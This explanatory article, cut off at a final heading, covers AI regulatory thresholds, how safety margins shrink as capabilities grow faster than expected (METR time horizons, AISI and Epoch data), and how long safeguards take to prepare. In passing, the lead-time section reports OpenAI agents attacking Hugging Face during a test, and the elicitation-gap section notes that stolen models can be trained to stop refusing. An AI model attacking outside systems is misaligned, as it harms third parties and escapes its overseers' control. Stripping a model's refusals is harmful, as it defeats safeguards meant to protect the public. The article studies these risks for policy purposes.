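# Regulatory thresholds for fast-growing AI: safety margins, how they run out, and designs that last

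## What thresholds in AI rules do and how they go out of date

A regulatory threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set value of some measure that triggers a duty or a safeguard when a model or company crosses it. Governments write thresholds into law, and the companies that build the most capable systems write them into their own safety policies. The measure may be the amount of computation that went into a model, its results on a test, the length of task it can finish without help, or its developer's revenue. Most of these thresholds are meant to identify the *frontier*, the most capable models or the largest training runs at a given date. The frontier moves quickly, so a number that identified it well when lawmakers chose it can be a poor guide two years later.

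Thresholds are much older than AI, and most are routine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, collected examples from American law. A business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties. A bank with $250 billion or more in assets gets extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. The common form is a simple rule that puts whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity under more scrutiny.

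The rule is deliberately crude. A bank with $249 billion in assets endangers the financial system about as much as one with $251 billion. Risk varies continuously, but a duty either applies or does not, so the law has to draw a line somewhere. The people who bear the duty also need to know in advance whether it applies to them. For example, a developer cannot comply with a rule on handling training data if it learns only after release that the rule applied.

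### The measures in use

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. People often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Roughly a thousand such chips would therefore need a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and longer in practice because training runs never keep every chip fully busy.

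The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

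California sets a higher compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold. According to the California Department of Technology, a "frontier model" is a foundation model (a large model that can serve as the base for many applications) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A company with high revenue but only small models therefore meets neither developer definition.

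Test results are a more direct measure. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Developers use such tests to judge whether a model has reached a *capability threshold*, which is a described ability, such as giving substantial help with cyberattacks, that calls for stronger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) names three company policies that work this way: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In all three, crossing a threshold triggers tighter security and deployment controls. Because the thresholds are described in words, someone still has to decide which test results show that a model has reached one.

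The ability that a threshold describes can also be a degree of autonomy. Researchers express autonomy as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a time horizon of four hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

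### Filters and limits

Thresholds that look identical on paper can do different jobs. Some are filters, which determine who gets examined. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a given concentration. Exceeding it shows only that a thorough assessment is needed. Other thresholds are limits, points at which safeguards must already be in place. The US allows at most 100 parts per million of lead in the accessible parts of a children's product, and a toy above that figure already violates the law.

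Heim and Koessler argue that training compute should serve only as a filter because its link to harm is indirect. More compute tends to lower a model's *loss* (its error on the training task), lower loss tends to increase ability, and greater ability tends to increase risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so errors accumulate. They therefore argue that compute should trigger duties that are light and easy to undo, such as notification or a round of testing, while more precise measures should decide heavier ones. In their scheme, a compute threshold selects models for examination, and capability thresholds then determine the safeguards. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly argues that compute thresholds are useful for pre-screening models in training but give regulators no means of governing what happens afterwards.

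The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is mostly a filter. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and is exempt from the duties if the argument succeeds. But the duties to reduce risk and secure the model start at the same threshold, so it also acts partly as a limit. Heim and Koessler think this is tolerable as long as the EU's codes of practice, which spell out the duties, match the safeguards to the test results.

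The distinction matters for the *safety margin*, the distance between the best current system and a threshold, given as a ratio or as the expected time before a system crosses it. A limit should be set well ahead of the frontier, so that this time is at least as long as the *lead time*, the time that regulators and developers need between a warning and having safeguards in force. Suppose a developer needs nine months to protect a model against theft, but its models will reach the limit in six. The developer must then either hold the model back for three months or leave it unprotected for that time.

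A filter, unlike a limit, is a threshold that models are supposed to cross. When one does, its developer files a notice and runs some tests. A wide gap between the frontier and the threshold is reassuring for a limit, but for a filter it means only that the regulator is not yet examining any models. The margin that matters for a filter is the distance from the filter up to the point where models become dangerous. It has to be large enough to absorb the errors of a crude measure and to let the examination finish before models reach that point.

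Heim and Koessler use the phrase "margin of safety" in this second sense. In July 2024 they put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and said that a threshold one order of magnitude lower would create a large margin of safety but burden companies whose models later turned out to be harmless. They also suggest a buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" for improvements made after the main training run, since the estimates they cite equate the gain from such improvements to 5 to 20 times more training compute. The EU's threshold was at the bottom of the 2024 frontier. The American Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10^26, which no model had officially reached at that date. The higher threshold can be defended because it burdens the fewest companies and covers the models beyond the current frontier, whose abilities nobody can predict. But a regulator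 who has seen none of the earlier models will have had no practice when the first unpredictable one arrives.

### Catching too much and catching too little

A threshold can go out of date by covering too many models, as ordinary ones grow past a line that once marked the exceptional. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler counted one model available in the EU that had officially crossed 10^25 FLOP, a few more according to outside estimates, and possibly a handful beyond those. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the line within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Falling prices make this worse. Heim and Koessler estimated the computing cost of a 10^25 run at about $7 million, on optimistic assumptions about chip rental, and cited a finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles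 every 2.1 years. At that pace, the same run costs about half as much two years later, and a threshold aimed at a few rich companies starts to cover firms for which the paperwork is a real expense.

A threshold can also go out of date by catching too little, when dangerous abilities appear below it. *Algorithmic efficiency*, the amount of capability that a given amount of training compute produces, rises as methods improve, so next year's model can match this year's with less compute. Developers can also fine-tune a smaller existing model or use far more computation when the model answers a question. *Beyond Training* lists both among the techniques that yield frontier abilities below the threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats pre-training compute, the computation used in the first and traditionally largest phase of training, as a good example of a proxy going wrong, because early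 rules measured it and a rule tied to one use of computing power is vulnerable when developers start to use that power differently. In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between training compute and risk to be gradual. Within a year, Bommasani and colleagues listed the shift of computation from training to use as a reason not to rely on training compute alone.

A threshold that catches too much can be raised, and one that catches too little can be lowered, but the same threshold can fail in both ways at once. For example, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would catch a harmless customer-service assistant trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP but miss a model with serious hacking ability trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Raising the threshold to 3 × 10^25 would exempt the assistant but leave the hacking model even further below it. Lowering it to 4 × 10^24 would catch the hacking model, along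 with the assistant and every other mid-sized model. No compute threshold can catch the hacking model and exempt the assistant, so fixing both failures requires changing the measure or adding another.

The point at which a model becomes dangerous can also change. Heim and Koessler's reasons for adjusting a threshold include the number and skill of malicious actors and society's ability to cope with attacks. If software companies get much better at patching security holes, a model capability that justified strict safeguards in one year may not justify them three years later, even though the model has not changed.

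The failures also differ in how visible they are. A company that must file reports on a harmless model will complain, and its government may complain on its behalf. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Nobody lobbies in this way about dangerous models below a filter, and since the filter decides which models get examined, a regulator may not learn about them until something happens. This probably biases revisions towards raising the threshold. The complaints still matter, because a regulator with too many harmless files to read has less time for the rest.

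### What a good threshold needs

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the measure should fit the rule's purpose. If lawmakers want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they should test for that ability, but if they want to shield start-ups, company size may be the right measure. They add that people should be able to determine early whether they are covered, measure the quantity without disputes over method, and have outsiders check the result. They also recommend that policymakers keep the power to revise a threshold, including by replacing the measure.

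No measure does well on all of this.

| Measure | When it is known | Ease of measurement | Checking by outsiders | Closeness to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly settled methods | Possible for those who run or monitor the data centres | Distant |
| Test results | After training | Little agreement on which tests to trust | Possible by repeating the tests | Close, for misuse |
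| Number of users | After release | Hard, especially for openly released models | Requires monitoring of the market | Close, for harm from wide use |
| Company revenue | Before training, from last year's accounts | Easy | Possible from the accounts | Distant |

Measures that a developer knows early indicate little about the risk, and more informative ones become available only later. A company knows its revenue before it trains a model, for example, but Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic company-size thresholds, because small organisations can build influential and risky models (they cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek) and a large firm in another industry may only be trying AI out. They agree with Heim and Koessler that training compute works best as an initial filter. Public commenters on their draft disagreed about how useful compute thresholds are, but all who addressed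 the question acknowledged significant flaws.

A rule can fail completely if outsiders can't check compliance. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether it covered them and widespread "null compliance" followed. The EU has a similar problem. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter of November 2026 in which several civil-society groups and researchers told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results.

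From 1 January 2027, California's statute requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The department must consider the three practical considerations: how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The list does not include closeness to the risk, and the statute requires the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which may or may not be the dangerous ones.

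Making a threshold easier to revise also makes the law less predictable. Bertuzzi described the EU's threshold as an early test of how regulatory adaptability fits with legal predictability. Developers plan large training runs well in advance. If the threshold may change before a run ends, knowing its current value is of little help to a developer that has budgeted for a run just under it.

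## How a two-year margin can be used up in one year

How long a safety margin lasts depends on how fast AI grows, so a threshold set at ten times the best current model might be expected to last two years at the current growth rate. A law usually contains only a fixed number, so if growth speeds up after lawmakers choose it, the margin will run out sooner.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that the best value of some measure doubles at regular intervals. Let x be the best current value, X the threshold and T the doubling time. After a time t, the best value will be x × 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to X and solving for t gives:

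time to crossing = T × log2(X/x)

The term log2(X/x) is the number of doublings between the best current system and the threshold. If the threshold is eight times the current best, three doublings remain, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. At seven months per doubling, they take 21 months.

A regulator who wants a margin of a certain length has to run this calculation backwards. Let M0 be the intended margin and T0 the doubling time that the regulator expects. The threshold then has to be M0/T0 doublings away. The law fixes that number of doublings, but it has no control over how long each one takes. If the true doubling time turns out to be T1, the margin lasts:

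actual margin = M0 × T1/T0

Neither x nor X appears in this formula, so an error in the doubling time shortens every margin by the same proportion, however far away the threshold is.

For example, a 24-month margin that assumes one doubling every seven months allows for 3.4 doublings, which puts the threshold at 10.8 times the current best. If the measure actually doubles every four months, the margin lasts 24 × 4/7 = 13.7 months. At 89 days per doubling, the fastest of the published rates discussed below, it lasts about 10 months. Growth that speeds up partway through shortens the margin less. If the doubling time is seven months for the first half-year and four months after that, the remaining 18 months shrink to 10.3, and the whole margin lasts a little over 16 months.

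Exponential growth also makes the threshold look far away until late. Halfway through the margin in this example, the best model has reached only about 30% of the threshold. At four months per doubling, the regulator has only four months left once the best model reaches 50%.

### A hypothetical threshold set in February 2025

The best-known growth figures for AI capability come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

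Suppose a legislature had written a threshold in these units in February 2025. (The EU and California, for instance, chose training compute instead.) Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and in January METR (2026) reported a time horizon of 60 minutes for that model on its enlarged set of tasks. METR's estimate of the doubling time in early 2025 was about seven months, taken here as 207 days. Two years contain 730/207 = 3.53 such doublings, and 2^3.53 is about 11.5, so a legislature that wanted two years of warning would have set the threshold at 11.5 hours.

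Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that model's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. The two-year margin had lasted less than a year. Going from 60 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes takes 3.58 doublings, so the doubling time over the period was about 97 days, less than half what the legislature expected.

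The formula also treats growth as smooth, but the frontier jumps when companies release models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists GPT-5.2, the next best model after Opus 4.6, at about 5.9 hours, so when OpenAI released it in December 2025, the frontier was still almost a full doubling short of the threshold. A regulator would have expected the remaining growth to take more than six months at 207 days per doubling, or about three months at 97 days. Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold eight weeks after GPT-5.2's release. A regulator relying on METR's public measurements would have had even less notice, because METR did not add GPT-5.2 to its page until 4 February 2026, the day before Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

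### How much depends on the measurement

Opus 4.6 exceeded the hypothetical threshold by 28 minutes, which is far less than the uncertainty in its score. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so there were few failures to use in estimating the limit of its ability.

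METR also corrected an error in March 2026. Its statistical model included a penalty that made every success curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated the best scores. Removing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. According to Metavert, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Either figure would have crossed the threshold, but the original one by three hours.

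Other defensible choices would have kept Opus 4.6 below the 11.5-hour threshold. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and on the private ones alone Opus 4.6 scores 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning research problems, which Anthropic told METR it had not used in training. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower the estimate by up to 35%. With METR's curve, a model could also drop back under the threshold by getting better at easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper.

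The exact crossing date is therefore unreliable, and it is more useful to compare how long the margin would have lasted on each of these readings. The following table uses a starting point of 60 minutes for every reading and exponential growth between the two models.

| Reading of Opus 4.6 | Time horizon | Implied doubling time | How long the two-year margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of METR's interval | 66 hours | 57 days | 6.6 months |
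| First published value | 14.5 hours | 90 days | 10.4 months |
| Corrected value | 11 h 59 min | 97 days | 11.2 months |
| Lowest alternative curve | 7.8 hours | 117 days | 13.5 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 days | 14.1 months |
| Bottom of METR's interval | 5 hours | 149 days | 17.3 months |

Even if Opus 4.6's time horizon was only 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the margin lasts less than a year and a half. The starting value, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon, is also uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. If it was 106 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 5 hours, the doubling time was about 230 days and growth did not speed up. This is unlikely, because it requires both values to be at the slow-growth ends of their intervals, but the data do not exclude it.

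The choice of starting value matters less. *How to game the METR plot* reports that METR's original paper of March 2025 put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes, and METR's January 2026 comparison gives 56 minutes for the old tasks. Either figure would have lowered the threshold slightly, and rounding down to 50 minutes would have lowered it to 9.6 hours. The threshold is more sensitive to the assumed doubling time. METR's later fit to its original data gives 196 days rather than 207, which would have raised the threshold to 13.2 hours, above the corrected score. At the 97-day pace, that threshold would have lasted about a year instead of 11 months.

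### Three series of growth rates

METR's January 2026 post gives doubling times for three periods, each fitted to the models that set a record at release. It also compares the old collection of 170 tasks with the new one of 228. The last column applies the margin formula to the rates from the new collection.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks | 24 months planned at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
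| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 15 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 months |

The two values in the first row are equal partly because METR reused the old scores of the pre-2023 models instead of retesting them. The 131-day estimate has an interval of 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to a margin of 12 to 18 months. METR gives no interval for the 89-day estimate, which rests on the shortest run of data. A legislator who chooses the rate from the longest series gets the steadiest estimate, but it includes years when growth was slower. The shortest series describes recent growth best, though it is also the easiest for a few unusual models to distort.

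The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a separate series of hacking tests, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. A task's length is the time an expert needs to complete it, which was measured for over a third of the tasks and estimated by experts for the rest. AISI reports the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, and it caps models at 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task to keep results comparable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time for this length of 8 months as estimated in November 2025 and 4.7 months as estimated in February 2026. A two-year margin based on the November figure would last 14 months at the February rate.

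Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy for them. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Leaving out any one model moved AISI's 4.7-month estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This shows that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model already in the data, but it has little bearing on what the next models will do.

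The third series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The ECI grows by points per year rather than by doubling, so a margin of M0 planned at s0 points per year lasts M0 × s0/s1 if the true rate is s1. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. At the later rate, a 24-month margin planned at the earlier one would last about 13 months. Epoch AI cautions that the scores for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

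A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from September 2026, divides the models by type instead of by date. *Reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have advanced the frontier by 14 points a year since they first appeared in September 2024. Other models advanced by 6 points a year. A margin that would last 24 months at the slower rate lasts about 10 months at the faster one.

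In practice the margin would have run out even sooner, because reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index in June 2024 with 130 points. A threshold that allowed for two years of growth at 6 points a year would have been 142, and OpenAI's o1, released six months later, scored 142.7. A more cautious regulator who assumed 8 points a year would have chosen 146, which OpenAI's o3 passed after ten months. This is a calculation in hindsight, and the interval for o1's score extends below 142. Still, a regulator could not have predicted a jump of that size from any doubling time or slope estimated before September 2024.

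### A new trend or an effect of the tasks

The choice of tasks explains part of the speed-up in METR's series. When METR changed its collection of tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. This made the trend steeper, because the GPT-4 models come early in the series and the other two come late. METR concluded that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". But the old tasks also show a speed-up, with a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period and 109 days since 2024, so the change of tasks can't account for most of it.

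The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the scores for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a system's score from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

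The frontier crossed the easy stretch in 2024. Lee gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 for o1, released in December 2024. Some of the growth in the fit since 2024 probably came more easily because the scale is uneven. If that explained all of it, growth should have slowed once models passed 30 minutes. But the February 2025 example starts at 60 minutes, above the easy stretch, and its 97-day doubling time is almost as short as METR's 89 days. Fithian's result thus weakens the case for a break in 2024 but has little bearing on the rapid growth of the following year.

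Errors in the human times, by contrast, affect the time horizons more than the doubling times. METR found that individual attempts by its paid professionals typically land within a factor of three of the true length, and it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the final results. A systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every score by the same factor raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. It also cancels out of the ratio X/x, as long as the regulator measures the threshold and the current best in the same way. The slope could be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people,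 because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are, but this possibility is untested.

Other measures offer a check that does not depend on METR's tasks alone. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and compared how well they predicted the following months. The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted them best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. (For METR's data, Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line there means exponential growth.)

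WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained models for. Epoch also had only a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answer. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and works best on such problems.

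The speed-up since 2024 is therefore probably real for work with checkable answers, but unproven for other work. Some abilities are growing much more slowly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without *chain of thought*, the written working that a reasoning model produces. GPT-5.5 managed tasks that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. A regulator who uses the growth rate of one measure to set a threshold on another can be wrong by a factor of three or four.

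### Signs of a second speed-up

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that capability growth at Anthropic has accelerated again. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published its assessment on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's version of the ECI, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A two-year margin planned at the earlier rate would last about 13 months at the new one, or between 9 and 16 months across the interval.

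METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays the caveats that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

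The public frontier has shown no such change. In Epoch's September data, the records set by reasoning models still lie close to a straight line of 14 points a year, and the latest record, set by Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, is within a point of that line. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic was catching up, since a company that starts behind can gain ground quickly without the frontier moving any faster. In Epoch's table, Anthropic's models rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then by about 22 from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5. Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 when it came out, whereas Fable 5 led the field.

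Unreleased models account for another part of the lost margin. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. But he argues that unreleased models rule this out, because including them raises the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 times. A threshold that applies before release covers these models, so a regulator watching only public scores will be late to see the margin shrink.

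METR published its next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

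Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI for research, in which the length of task that succeeds 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The data cover only four months at one company, but if the pattern holds, a margin for a threshold on messy, long-running research would last longer than METR's doubling times imply. Hacking is different because it is usually easy to check whether an attack succeeded, and growth has so far been fastest in tasks that are easy to check.

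## How large a safety margin has to be

A safety margin is large enough if the safeguards are in force before a model crosses the threshold. To choose its size, a regulator has to estimate how long the safeguards take to prepare and how fast frontier AI could advance in the meantime.

### What the lead time consists of

Suppose a model acquires a dangerous ability the day after its developer finishes a round of tests. Nobody finds out until the next round, which takes time to run and review, and the developer may be using the model internally in the meantime. Work on safeguards may start only when the results are in. In the worst case, the lead time is the sum of the interval between rounds, the time to run and review the tests, and the time to build safeguards.

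Company documents give some idea of how long each period lasts. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models at least every three months. It lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024 because the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones, according to the list of past changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

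Thorough tests are slow partly because they need people. Anthropic expected experts to spend "at least many dozens of hours" on each subject, trying to get harmful help out of a model with dangerous abilities before the company released it. The company's current policy asks external reviewers to comment on a risk report within 30 days. METR took 11 weeks to examine Anthropic's internal data in 2026.

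Developers publish less about how long they use a model internally before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI decided early in August to pause some work because of the possible hacking abilities of its unreleased model Astra. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, so it had the model for at least four weeks before release. A thief could steal a model during such a period.

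Building safeguards can take the longest. In September 2023, Anthropic was already preparing its "ASL-3" protections, which are meant to stop criminal groups from stealing a model and users from causing a catastrophe with it. Twenty months later, in May 2025, it announced that it had activated them. That gap probably overstates how long the work takes, since a company has little reason to finish protections long before it needs them.

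Improvements to existing safeguards can be much quicker. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. During the pause, it expanded its automated monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Other improvements took longer. When OpenAI announced the pause, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and much of its research with Astra was waiting for tougher security.

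| Part of the lead time | Shorter figure | Longer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next test | 3 months | 6 months |
| Running and reviewing tests | 30 days | 11 weeks |
| Internal use before release | At least 4 weeks | At least 4 weeks |
| Building safeguards | 2 weeks | 20 months |

The shorter figures add up to about five and a half months and the longer ones to almost two and a half years, so a 24-month margin is cautious but not excessive.

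Developers can reduce the total time by doing some of the work in parallel. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company starts work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a capability threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. This saves time only if somebody anticipates the crossing.

### Turning time into distance

The required distance comes from the same formula as the time to crossing, solved for the ratio between the threshold and the current best:

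required ratio = 2^(lead time / fastest plausible doubling time)

The formula uses the fastest plausible growth rate because a margin based on the expected rate will be too small half the time if growth is as likely to be faster than expected as slower. The table applies the formula to METR's early 2025 estimate of the doubling time (207 days) and its two shorter estimates from January 2026.

| Lead time | 207 days per doubling | 131 days | 89 days |
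|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8× | 2.6× | 4.1× |
| 12 months | 3.4× | 6.9× | 17× |
| 18 months | 6.3× | 18× | 71× |
| 24 months | 11.5× | 48× | 295× |

The required ratio grows exponentially with the lead time, so even a modest cut in lead time reduces it a lot. At 89 days per doubling, a developer that tests every three months instead of every six halves the ratio it needs.

If a margin is sized for the fastest growth rate and growth turns out to be slower, the threshold can go years without triggering anything. In February 2025, when the best time horizon was 60 minutes, a 24-month margin at 89 days per doubling would have put the threshold at about 295 hours, or more than seven working weeks. If growth had then stayed at 207 days per doubling, models would have taken about 4.7 years to reach it.

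A legislator can choose when preparation begins but not the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, so moving a limit further away doesn't by itself make people safer. Suppose that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 295 hours and that safeguards take 24 months to prepare. If the best model's time horizon doubles every 207 days, preparation can wait until it reaches about 26 hours. If it doubles every 131 days, preparation has to begin at about 6 hours, and if it doubles every 89 days, at 1 hour.

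Used this way, the formula determines how far below a limit to place an early trigger. Excessive caution then causes a different problem, because developers start building safeguards years before any model needs them. The early trigger still gives the regulator some practice, unlike a single distant threshold.

### Jumps between models

The formula describes a smooth curve, but the frontier moves only when a new model is released. Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the time horizon of the previous best model. If the frontier were just below an early trigger, a jump of that size would take it to almost double the trigger level at once. A regulator who wants the full lead time after every warning should therefore double the ratios in the table.

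This allowance is too large if a big jump only brings forward growth that would have come anyway, because growth would then slow for a while. But growth did not slow after the jump that reasoning models brought in 2024.

Developers can catch some jumps early by testing a model before its training ends. Anthropic's 2023 policy required this on the grounds that developers train models "in discrete sizes" and may overshoot a threshold at which they meant to stop. But an unfinished model may do worse on a test than the finished model would, because it has not yet had all its fine-tuning, the later training that adapts it to particular tasks. Anthropic planned to do some fine-tuning before testing and to rely on a safety buffer for the rest.

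### Abilities that tests miss

With better tools, prompting or further training, a finished model can also do more than its test results show. This difference is called the *elicitation gap*. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request that it is able to carry out, and someone who steals the model can train it not to refuse. An attacker with enough money can also let a model work for longer than the token limit in AISI's tests allows.

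The gap between a model's measured and true capability uses up part of the margin from the start. If the threshold is 12 times the measured best but the model is really four times as capable as its score, the threshold is only 3 times its true capability. If capability doubles every 131 days, models will reach the threshold in under 7 months instead of about 15.

Davidson and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure such gains by reviewing techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or letting it choose the best of several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to increasing compute more than fivefold, and some to more than twentyfold, while any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original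 training.

These estimates predate reasoning models, and each applies to particular benchmarks, so regulators cannot simply multiply them together or apply them to today's models. The gap can be far wider when a model is tested without something it depends on, as suggested by GPT-5.5's time horizon of three minutes when it could not write out its working. A regulator should know what a test allowed the model to do before relying on the result.

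Companies have responded by describing how hard they will try to bring out a model's abilities, without estimating how much they may have missed. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for tests at a model's highest settings, on a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best available *scaffolding* (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Even then, OpenAI treats any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model counted as dangerous if anyone could bring out a dangerous ability through further work for less than 1% of the model's training cost. In 2024, Anthropic replaced this rule with a general requirement to match the efforts potential attackers would make.

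### Buffers in company policies

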